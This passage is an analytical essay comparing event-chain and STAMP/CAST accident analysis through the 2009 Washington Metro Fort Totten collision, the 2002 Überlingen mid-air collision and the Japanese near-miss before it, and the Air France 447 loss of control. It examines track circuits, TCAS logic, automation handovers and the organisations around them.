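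Most faults in this arrangement are harmless. A broken cable stops the signal just as a train would, so the system reports a train that isn't there and holds back the traffic behind it. The system can miss a real train only if something imitates the signal.

Automatic train control uses these reports to control the trains. One part of it, automatic train protection, keeps the trains apart. It checks which blocks ahead of a train are occupied and sends the train a maximum speed through the rails. Another part, automatic train operation, drives the train within that limit and stops it at platforms. A driver can switch to manual, but automatic train protection still sets the limit and applies the brakes if the driver ignores it.

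The protection equipment sends speed commands only to blocks that it registers as occupied. A train that receives no speed command, for any reason, defaults to 0 mph and stops. This default is a sensible precaution, but at Fort Totten it stopped a train in a block where the system could not detect it.

### How a stopped train disappeared

According to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the trouble began five days before the collision, when a crew from the transit authority, WMATA, replaced one of the devices that connect track circuit B2-304 to the rails. The circuit covered a 738-foot block north of Fort Totten. The new device came from a different manufacturer and had slightly different electrical properties, which is probably why the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would pick up. The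 higher setting was well within the design limits.

At 55% power, the transmitter's transistors produced bursts of unwanted oscillation strong enough to affect the receiver. These travelled to its electronics through the metal equipment rack, bypassing the rails. Because the bursts occurred only while the transmitter was sending, they pulsed in time with the real signal, and the receiver responded to them as if they were that signal. The relay therefore stayed energised with a train on the block. When investigators turned the power down to 30% or up to 60%, the oscillation no longer prevented the circuit from detecting a train.

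From 17 June the circuit missed almost every train, but this caused no collision at first because each train lost its speed command as it entered the block, slowed down, and coasted into the next block, where the system detected it again. On 22 June the line was congested, and train 214 was following another train closely. Its driver was operating it manually and entered the block at about 25 mph, below the 45 mph limit. The train stopped before it reached the far end of the block.

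| Time (p.m.) | On the track | In the control system |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | Train 112 approaches behind train 214 | Registers train 214 and sends train 112 a limit of 0 mph |
| About 4:57:03 | Train 112 stops | Still registers train 214 |
| 4:57:19 | Train 214 is at a standstill inside B2-304 | Registers B2-304 as vacant |
| 4:57:20 | Train 112 starts to accelerate | Sends train 112 a limit of 55 mph |
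| 4:57:39 | Train 214 has not moved | Removes train 214 from the control centre's screen |
| About 4:58:08 | Train 112 hits train 214 | Still sends train 112 a limit of 55 mph |

### What the chain gets right

Tracing the chain of events reveals a physical mechanism that an analysis of the organisation alone would not have found. Investigators laid a wire across the rails to imitate an axle. The circuit detected it at the transmitter end, missed it in the middle, and detected it only intermittently at the receiver end. The investigators also ruled out the brakes, the track, the weather and fatigue.

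WMATA's engineers wrote a test for the oscillation, and by the end of 2009 technicians had checked 1,482 circuits. In 82 of them the oscillation reached the receiver, and in eight it was strong enough, by WMATA's standard, to need correcting. All 82 contained only the original manufacturer's parts, so mixing manufacturers' parts had not created the oscillation, although many technicians distrusted the mixture and the original manufacturer had warned against it in 2004. WMATA could correct the eight by adjusting the power, but the NTSB wanted every module of that generation removed. Six other American transit systems used similar equipment. In September 2009, before its final report, the NTSB issued nine recommendations about the problem, six of them urgent, as METRO Magazine (2009) reported.

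An event can be a link in the causal chain without being anyone's fault. The driver of train 214 was driving manually, against WMATA rules, because he didn't trust the automation to stop at the right place on the platform. The NTSB concluded that the train stopped inside the faulty block because he was going so slowly, so his choice seems to pass the "but for" test. But the Board did not include it in the probable cause. The circuit was failing to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically, and congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much.

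An event-based method had also missed the hazard before the collision. In 1980 consultants for WMATA drew a fault tree of the events that could lead to a collision, but they did not evaluate failures in the components of the train control system. A fault tree can include a relay that gives a false indication, but only if the analysts add it. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could oscillate but considered this harmless.

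### The collision as a control problem

Odajima (2019), in *Designing Highly Automated Safety-Critical Railway System and its Organization*, a master's thesis at MIT, analysed the collision with CAST. The protection system gave train 112 a command that would have been correct for an empty track. Its process model was wrong because the relay was wrong, but also because the model contained only the present state of each block, with no record of earlier states. A train could therefore disappear from the model in the middle of the line, without leaving by either end, and the software would raise the speed of the train behind.

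Another computer, in WMATA's control centre, did track trains over time. It could detect some of the times when a circuit failed to report a train, but it could not change the speed limits that kept trains apart. The staff could not change them either, and could only have radioed the driver. Faulty circuits set off about 8,000 alarms a week, so WMATA had classed these alarms as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. It also erased more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week, images that faulty circuits had created. The computer was working as its programmers intended when it also erased train 214, half a minute before the collision.

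Thus no single piece of equipment had both a memory and the ability to stop a train. Odajima recommends a new algorithm that can tell a ghost from a real train with a long history on the line, and stop the trains behind the real one or ask staff to do so. This would protect passengers against any cause of lost detection, including undiscovered ones, whereas replacing the modules removes only one cause. But WMATA would first have to deal with the false alarms, because stopping trains for 8,000 of them a week would make the railway almost impossible to run.

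The two drivers had no better information. The driver of train 214 saw his limit fall to 0 mph and attributed it to the train ahead, which was standing at the Fort Totten platform. The driver of train 112 told her passengers that there was a train in front, though she could not have seen it from where she was. When her limit went back up to 55 mph, it was natural to conclude that the train had moved on. A curve and a fence hid train 214 until she was about 1,180 feet away, and she could not see its whole rear until she was 470 feet away. The NTSB calculated that if she had braked immediately at that point, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph, or at about 44 mph with a three-second delay. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed.

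Some useful feedback did exist. For five days, driver after driver had briefly lost speed commands in the same place, but investigators found no record that any of them reported it. Odajima suggests that WMATA may have had no clear procedure for reporting it.

### The test that the crews did not know about

WMATA had already had a warning. During the evening rush on 7 June 2005, a circuit in the tunnel near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train. The driver of a second train saw it and stopped about 50 feet short. When the second train moved up into the same block, the circuit failed to detect it too, and the driver of a third train stopped about 20 feet short. An engineer learned of this an hour and a half later, when he overheard somebody mention it while he was dealing with another fault.

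The engineers never established the cause, so they replaced every component of the circuit. One of them kept the old modules in his office and examined them, but his instrument could not measure frequencies high enough to show the oscillation. Investigators found it in the same modules in August 2009. Old data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988. IEEE Spectrum's *Problems in Washington DC Metro Safety System Missed Before 2009 Deadly Crash* cites testimony about another close call in early 2009.

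WMATA responded well in 2005, even without knowing the cause. It told technicians in a bulletin to test circuits in the middle as well as at the transmitter end, because a circuit could work at its ends and still miss a train between them. Engineers also wrote a program to search the records for trains that the circuits had stopped detecting, and recommended running it every month.

By 2009 both measures had fallen out of use. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of the new test, and the form for recording tests had a box for each end of the circuit but none for the middle. Managers said they ran the program regularly, but WMATA could find no records of it. The leader of the crew that worked on B2-304 said she had tested it at three points, but the data could not confirm this. A maintenance crew later tested it at only one point, ten feet inside the transmitter end, where the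 faulty circuit still worked. The circuit was also flickering between vacant and occupied. WMATA opened a work order for this on 17 June, but nobody had acted on it by the day of the collision. A supervisor told investigators that the mentality was now to "move trains".

In STAMP's terms, the bulletin was a control action without feedback. The engineers who issued it did not learn whether anyone was following it.

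### What the NTSB found without STAMP

Nearly all of this comes from the NTSB's report. It gives the probable cause as the failure of the track circuit modules and WMATA's failure to ensure that its staff used the improved test throughout the system. The probable cause does not mention a driver, whereas all four probable causes at Cali concerned the crew. The contributing factors extend from WMATA's poor safety culture and maintenance, through the manufacturer's maintenance plan and WMATA's board, to the outside bodies. The Tri-State Oversight Committee, which was supposed to supervise Metrorail's safety, had no office of its own, met once a quarter and could not compel WMATA to do anything. The Federal Transit Administration had no legal power to regulate safety. The NTSB also blamed the number of deaths on WMATA's continued use of its oldest cars, which had crumpled in an earlier accident.

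A speaker quoted in the newspaper AFRO called the collision "a classic example of an organizational accident", which is James Reason's term and belongs to the same tradition as the Swiss cheese model. This is good evidence for the argument that a thorough event-based investigation reaches the organisation anyway. The investigators began with a relay and ended with the limits of federal law, without needing a diagram of control loops. Supporters of STAMP can reply that this depended on the investigators, since an event-chain model does not require anyone to continue past the relay. The event-based investigation at Cali did not go as far.

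Odajima worked mostly from the Board's facts, so the thesis cannot show whether investigators using CAST would have gathered different evidence. It mainly adds a criticism of how WMATA divided memory and authority between its computers. The NTSB had noticed that the protection software did not use past data, and had asked for real-time alerts when a train was no longer detected, but its account of the control centre mainly emphasised that staff could not have known about the problem. Odajima treats the centre's inability to stop a train as a design flaw.

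According to the thesis, the local governments that chose members of WMATA's board also chose the members of the oversight committee, so the committee was not fully independent of WMATA. The thesis also describes pressure on maintenance. WMATA had added 40 miles of track and extended its opening hours to 3 a.m., which sometimes left repair crews as little as 90 minutes a night.

The analysis is weaker at the upper levels of the control structure. CAST requires the analyst to describe what each controller believed, but for WMATA's managers and Congress, Odajima mostly lists things they "may have believed", such as that expansion mattered more than maintenance. Odajima is honest about this and prints speculation in grey in the summary diagrams. Still, a method that includes a mental model for every controller encourages analysts to speculate, even when nobody has asked the people concerned.

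### Liability and the return to automatic driving

The headline of IEEE Spectrum's *2009 DC Metro Fatal Crash* reads "All Parties Admit Liability", which suggests that no jury had to divide the blame, as one did in the Cali case. Such an admission settles who must pay, but it doesn't establish how much each party contributed to the collision.

After the collision WMATA switched all its trains to manual driving, but the part of the system that had failed stayed in use, because manual trains still depended on the track circuits and the protection system for their speed limits. Automatic operation had correctly followed the limit it was given. It was not at fault, as Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) notes, but WMATA left it off while it dealt with other safety problems. Manual driving may have kept drivers more alert, but the two drivers who prevented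 collisions at Rosslyn were both supervising automatic trains, and they succeeded because they could see far enough ahead.

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024. By then the independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) had replaced the oversight committee, and WMATA needed its agreement for each line. The commission had agreed to the Red Line on 9 December (WMSC, 2025). More trains then began to overshoot their stopping points at stations, so WMATA introduced countermeasures on 31 December. In February, inspectors made an unannounced visit to a drivers' training class to check that the countermeasures were in place. The Red Line had about 220 overruns between December and April, compared with 144 on the whole network in 2023, according to The GW Hatchet (2025). In April the commission delayed the extension to other lines. It approved the Green and Yellow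 Lines in May, and the whole network was running automatically from 15 June 2025.

An overrun is much less serious than a collision and usually means that some passengers can't get off. But the commission acted on a rising count of minor faults before anyone was hurt, which the old committee had lacked the power to do. Drivers still operate the doors and watch the track, and they take over in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line. WMATA told *Mass Transit* that automatic trains had passed no red signals since the restart (*WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*, 2025).

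Today, a driver who loses speed commands would report it to the control centre by radio. Audits described in WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that Metrorail had an unreliable radio system and too few rail traffic controllers.

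## The Überlingen collision of 2002 and two conflicting orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller ordered the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend. Seconds later, the automatic traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in their cockpit issued an order to climb. They kept descending, and near the town of Überlingen they hit a cargo aircraft whose crew were descending on an order from their own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. According to the German investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the controller's order would have prevented the collision if there had been no TCAS, and the TCAS orders would have prevented it if both crews had followed them.

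### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, works without any equipment on the ground. The United States has required it on large airliners since the end of 1993, and Europe since 2000. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's position and closing speed, and every second it recalculates the time until the closest approach.

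At cruising height, the crew hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This traffic advisory warns them to look for the other aircraft and be ready to act. About 35 seconds before the closest approach, they receive a resolution advisory, which orders them to climb or descend. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate these orders, so if one crew hears "climb, climb", the other hears "descend, descend". The pilots have five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre. An arc on an instrument shows the required rate, normally 1,500 feet a minute, which TCAS can raise to 2,500 if that isn't enough.

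Both aircraft were flying level at about 36,000 feet over Überlingen, but the cargo aircraft's reported height was 25 or 50 feet lower. TCAS is designed to avoid making flight paths cross, so it instructed the cargo aircraft to descend and the airliner to climb. If the airliner had been slightly lower instead, TCAS would have instructed it to descend, as the controller did.

### The last minute

The airliner was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The cargo aircraft, a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Air traffic control in Zurich was handling both, because Germany had delegated that part of its airspace to Switzerland. The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC, two hours behind local time, and 21 seconds later the Tupolev's crew reported to Zurich at the same height. The aircraft were about 64 nautical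 miles apart, on paths that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. He had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev down and keep the aircraft properly separated, but he gave the order a minute later.

In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) rebuilt the timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. The table below arranges the BFU's times the same way.

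| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Has not yet noticed the conflict | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; the copilot has just left his seat |
| 21:34:49 | Starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | The pilot in command calls for a descent before the message ends | Flying level |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the message | Starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain obeys |
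| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | The crew are discussing the two orders | Descending |
| 21:35:10 to 21:35:13 | Reports the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right | The pilot in command looks right, but the Boeing is on the left | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's message because an Airbus is calling on another frequency | Nobody reacts to the Boeing's message | Reports "TCAS descent" |
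| 21:35:24 | Is dealing with the Airbus | TCAS: "increase climb" | Still descending |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, sitting behind the other pilots with no official role on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb". The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?", and then the controller's second order interrupted them. The BFU considers the decision to follow the controller understandable. The crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for over a minute, the controller had mentioned it, and they had started down before the TCAS command to climb. The investigators assume that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

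### Layers that failed and layers that worked

Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, and one of them went to rest at about 21:15. Controllers had done this for years, and their managers knew. The company had once rostered three, so that two could work while the third rested. When staff shortages cut the shift to two, controllers kept taking these breaks, which left one at work.

That night technicians were also changing how the computers divided the airspace. They put the radar into a fallback mode, which removed the visual alert for approaching conflicts. The BFU calculated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. When a delayed Airbus needed to land at Friedrichshafen, the controller lost time trying to phone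 the airport. He was working at two desks with two radio frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales.

Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone the controller in Zurich. Zurich's phone lines were working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told him, which the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, thinks is probably why he ignored the ringing. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

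The Swiss cheese model suits this part of the accident because each defence had an obvious hole. Leveson's objection that defences can depend on one another also applies, since a single maintenance job disabled both the visual alert and the telephones. The company's safety department could have assessed the risk, but it did not know about the work.

An earlier fix to one of the defences had also failed. In May 2001 the same controller, also working alone, had let two aircraft come too close together. The company responded by adding a scale bar to the radar screens to help controllers judge distances. In July 2002 the controller was again working alone, and the fallback mode had also removed the scale bar.

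The model has more trouble with the last two defences. By 21:34:56 the controller had seen the danger, and both he and TCAS had given orders that would have worked. In the model, an extra slice can only stop an accident or fail to stop it. It cannot cause a collision that another slice would have prevented. A defender of the model could treat the Tupolev crew's disobedience of TCAS as a hole in that slice and trace it to unclear rules. But this assumes that the crew should have put TCAS first, which the rules had not settled.

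### Two controllers for one aircraft

Leveson's 2004 paper lists poor coordination between controllers as one way control can fail. She distinguishes boundary areas, where two controllers' responsibilities meet and each may leave a task to the other, from overlap areas, where both can act on the same process and their decisions may conflict. The Tupolev's altitude was an overlap area because the Zurich controller, by radio, and TCAS, through a cockpit loudspeaker, could each tell the crew to climb or descend.

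The controller and TCAS had different information. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet low, within the normal tolerance, and the descent became visible only at 21:35:24. He therefore told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it was already several hundred feet lower. TCAS recalculated every second but received no information about the controller's orders.

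The Zurich controller and TCAS were connected only through the pilots. Only the Tupolev's crew received both orders, and they did not tell Zurich about the one from TCAS. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, because the captain was flying alone at first and then the frequency was busy. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers were not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory. This safeguard therefore depended on pilots making a radio call during an emergency manoeuvre.

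The rules for pilots were no clearer. One ICAO document left them free to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict. The warning against flying opposite to an advisory was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions priority in avoiding collisions, but also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. A leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities contained a plain instruction to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft. None of the Tupolev's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

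The main unsafe control actions, sorted by STPA's four types, were as follows.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller | Orders the Tupolev down a minute after the deadline | Too late | Had not noticed that both aircraft were at the same height |
| Zurich controller | Repeats the order while the Boeing is also descending | Given when it creates a hazard | Radar that showed the Boeing still level |
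| TCAS on the Boeing | Orders a faster descent while the Tupolev is descending too | Given when it creates a hazard | Its own projection of the flight paths, which still showed a conflict |
| TCAS on both aircraft | Does not reverse the two orders | Missing | Conditions for a reversal that the aircraft did not meet |
| Tupolev crew | Keep descending after "climb, climb" | Held too long | The controller's order, which came first |
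| Boeing crew | Descend towards the Tupolev's path | Given when it creates a hazard | The TCAS order |
| Managers in Zurich | Do not require a second controller at the desks | Missing | A long-standing practice on quiet nights |
| ICAO | Does not state clearly which order comes first | Missing | The principle that pilots make the final decision |

The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly, yet their descent was as necessary for the collision as the Tupolev's. Calling the Boeing's descent "unsafe" is therefore not a criticism of its crew.

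The table also suggests that both crews needed to follow the same source of orders, either TCAS or the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. There are still good reasons to give TCAS priority, since it has more recent information, coordinates both aircraft, and intervenes only when the controller has already let them get too close.

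### The same conflict over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two much fuller aircraft had nearly collided in the same way. On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing away from Tokyo towards the path of flight 958, a DC-10 carrying 250. A trainee controller mistakenly told the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10, according to Aviation Safety Network. TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. The evasive manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission.

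An analyst who traces the Japanese accident as a chain of errors soon reaches the wrong flight number. Japan's aviation authority responded to that error by strengthening controller training and identifying flight numbers more clearly. Neither measure would have helped at Überlingen, where the controller gave his order to the aircraft he meant. A second controller at the desk was not enough in Japan, where the trainee's instructor also missed the mistake.

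The two events share few links apart from the conflict itself, in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. An analyst listing the control actions would have to record both orders to the 747, and so could find this problem from the Japanese case alone.

But the Japanese investigators found this problem without STAMP. In June 2001, The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) summarised an interim report that already described a pilot who continued to descend after the automatic system had prompted him to climb. In their final report, the investigators asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should comply with advisories and to explain the danger of doing the opposite. That report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. A better accident model would have made little difference unless it had also led to crews being warned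 sooner.

### New rules and new logic

In October 2002 BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey a resolution advisory (RA) even if a controller's instruction contradicted it, unless obeying would be too dangerous. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a pilot's website, notes that ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first. Under American guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a crew who do not respond to an RA effectively take on responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), an ACAS II Bulletin for the aviation industry, still gives "follow the RA" as the main lesson of the Japanese case.

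A rule cannot help when a crew breaks it, so engineers also changed the TCAS logic. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its orders during an encounter, but only under strict conditions:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory;
- at least four seconds remained before the calculated collision;
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction, and the new orders would leave them further apart than the old ones.

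The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. But the Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS never reversed its orders. Engineers had developed a modification to TCAS before the collision. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with this modification, TCAS reversed the orders, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed their new order.

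A revised version of this change was proposed in 2004, after European specialists observed weaknesses in the logic when one aircraft ignored its advisory, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). The revision became part of TCAS version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes tests on more than eight million simulated encounters, including cases where one pilot ignores TCAS. In STAMP's terms, the new logic depends less on the assumption that both crews will obey.

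Version 7.1 also replaced a badly worded order, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "level off, level off". The old order was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but many did the opposite, as *TCAS II version 7.1* explains. According to an FAA presentation, ICAO required the new version on new aircraft from 2014 and on existing ones from 2017, while Europe required it on all aircraft covered by its rules from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

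BFU also asked ICAO to start developing an automatic link that would show controllers every resolution advisory. The new rule specifies which order pilots should follow, but it does not alert controllers when TCAS intervenes. With an instant link, the Zurich controller would have had seven seconds to learn of the advisories before he repeated his order.

### Managers in one court, controllers in another

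BFU's investigation, which was not meant to assign blame, identified both immediate and systemic causes. The immediate causes were the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. The systemic causes were the contradictory rules for TCAS and how managers in Zurich had staffed the night shift. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, as the most widely criticised party. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

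In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted the others. Three of the four were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The court did not have to weigh their guilt against the controller's, because a man who lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him in 2004.

Japanese police accused the 747's captain and the two controllers, according to the news story *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss*, but only the controllers went on trial. A court acquitted them in 2006, a higher court convicted them in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. It held that the captain's decision to keep descending did not break the causal link between the mistaken order and the injuries, because the order had strongly influenced him.

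That reasoning follows the chain from the order to the injuries and treats the captain as a link in it. This is fair to him, since he had two orders and no clear rule for choosing between them. The Swiss court looked higher in the control structure, at the people who could have put a second controller at the desk. But no one convicted in either country had the authority to decide whether all pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted.

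## Air France 447 and the return of control to the pilots

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic and left two copilots to fly by hand, with no clear sign of what had gone wrong. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It hit the sea just under four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. Search teams found the wreck in April 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres and recovered both flight recorders a month later.

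A CAST analysis has five steps. The analyst first gathers the basic facts, including the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, and then draws the safety control structure. The third step is to examine each controller and find out why its actions seemed right at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, and finally recommends improvements and a way to check that they work.

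### Ice in the speed probes

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Each supplies a separate computer, so the system can reject one bad reading if the other two agree. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes at almost the same time. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can collect in the tube faster than its heater can melt them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

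The hazard was a stall. A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, increases, but only up to a limit, after which lift falls. The constraint is that the angle must stay below that limit. In their usual mode, called normal law, the A330's flight control computers enforce this constraint, so the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. If the speed readings disagree too much or drop too suddenly, the computers change to alternate law and stop limiting the angle. A voice calls "stall, stall" if the angle gets too large, but the pilots have to keep it below the limit themselves.

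| Time (UTC) | The aircraft | The cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Level at 35,000 feet, starting to roll right | The autopilot disconnects; the copilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up; two very short stall warnings follow |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing, with the nose rising to 11° | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| About 2:10:36 | Near 37,000 feet, still climbing | The left-hand speed display is right again; the pilot flying has lowered the nose after his colleague asked him to descend |
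| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 feet | The stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds; the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:45 | Falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain has just returned; the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | Still falling | The pilot flying pushes the nose down; the speed readings and the stall warning return |
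| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea with its nose 16° up | "Pull up" warnings have been sounding for several seconds |

The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed. But the flight controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

### A sudden handover

For most of a flight, airline pilots supervise the autopilot, which flies the heading, height and speed they set, while the flight control computers keep the aircraft within its limits. Leveson argues that supervising automation has changed the errors people make, since operators now do the wrong thing because they are confused about the current state of the system. In the safety control structure, the crew were below Air France, which trained them, and Airbus, which designed the aircraft and its procedures. Two regulators,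 the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), oversaw the companies.

Within seconds, the pilot had to fly by hand at an altitude where only about 1.5 degrees separated the normal angle of attack from the stall warning. Moving the stick sideways now moved the control surfaces directly instead of setting a rate of roll. Engine thrust stayed locked until somebody moved the levers. For the first half-minute the pilot made large roll inputs, at times almost from one stop to the other, and the BEA found that these caused most of the rolling.

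Automation often hands back control at a bad moment because it disconnects when conditions exceed what its designers allowed for. The human takes over a harder task than the automation had, with the same faulty readings and without having been actively involved in control. On this flight, an alarm signalled the autopilot's disconnection but not the faulty speed readings, so the BEA thinks the crew noticed the loss of the autopilot first. The fault display had room for seven lines, and the other copilot read from it in a disorganised way.

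The handover was also incomplete, because some of the automation kept working. As the pilot pulled back on the stick, the computers moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there. The A330 has another control law, for extreme attitudes, which stops this automatic trimming. But the computers had rejected the air data, so only readings from the motion sensors could have triggered that law, and those readings never met the conditions for it.

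The flight directors, crossbars on the main display that show a pilot which way to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings went wrong. They then reappeared several times because nobody had switched them off. Their target was at one point a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and during most of the 54-second stall warning it was 1,400 feet a minute. Air France's manual instructed pilots to follow the crossbars or switch them off, so a pilot who trusted them had a reason to keep the nose up.

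Authority in the cockpit was unclear as well. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. He had treated the copilot on the right as his deputy, although that copilot had 807 hours on the type and the other had 4,479. The more experienced copilot gradually took the lead without either of them saying so. At 2:11:37 he took over the controls, and the copilot on the right, who had been flying, took them back almost at once without announcing it.

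### What the crew could believe

There is much better evidence for the crew's process models than for those of the managers in the Washington Metro analysis. The recorders preserved what the pilots said and did, and the BEA reconstructed much of what their displays showed, but analysts still have to infer what the pilots thought.

When the speed reading on the right-hand side fell, the displayed altitude dropped by about 330 feet, because the computers use speed to correct altitude. Seeing this would have given the pilot a reason to pull up. The pilot had also been anxious about the clouds ahead and had talked several times about climbing above them, but neither reason explains a climb of 3,000 feet.

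The first two stall warnings lasted less than a second each. The second should have lasted longer, but the iced probes made the measured speed much too low, and at low speeds the software allows a larger angle of attack before it warns. The crew could easily have thought the warnings were false. A 2004 Airbus bulletin had listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of bad speed readings, and many crews in earlier incidents had also considered the warning inconsistent with what was happening.

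The stall warning at 2:10:51 was correct and lasted 54 seconds. The stall procedure at the time was to apply full thrust and reduce the angle of attack together. The pilot applied full thrust but raised the nose, which would have been safe in normal law. He may have expected stall protection that was no longer active, although his colleague had mentioned alternate law half a minute earlier. He may also not have noticed the warning. The BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload disregarded rare alarms, especially when the alarms conflicted with what they saw.

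He may instead have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learn to fear overspeed, and the arrow that predicts speed may have shown a strong acceleration around the time the warning started. Two seconds after the warning started, the aircraft began to shake, probably because of the stall. In December 2008 Airbus had told airlines that pilots could confuse this with high-speed shaking, but had not told them that its fly-by-wire aircraft don't shake at high speed. Fear of overspeed does not fit the full thrust at 2:10:51, but it fits better with 2:12:02, when the thrust levers were at idle.

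The captain came back at about 2:11:42 to an aircraft falling fast with its nose up and its engines near full power. Within seconds the stall warning, the only alarm that identified the stall, stopped. All three measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed the software treats the angle-of-attack sensors as unreliable and silences the warning to prevent false alarms. The actual angle of attack was more than 40 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees when the warning had started.

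At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning, which had been silent when the stall was deepest, started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that he was making things worse just as they began to improve.

The flight data are less clear-cut than this episode suggests. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA linked two of those restarts to the pilot pulling the nose up. The design fault is certain, but the data cannot show how much it affected him or whether the alarm was the reason he stopped pushing.

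### Would another crew have done the same?

An event chain ending with the pilots' inputs would be accurate. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, without pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

The investigators studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had the same fault, a loss of reliable airspeed readings in cruise. All 13 stayed within safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

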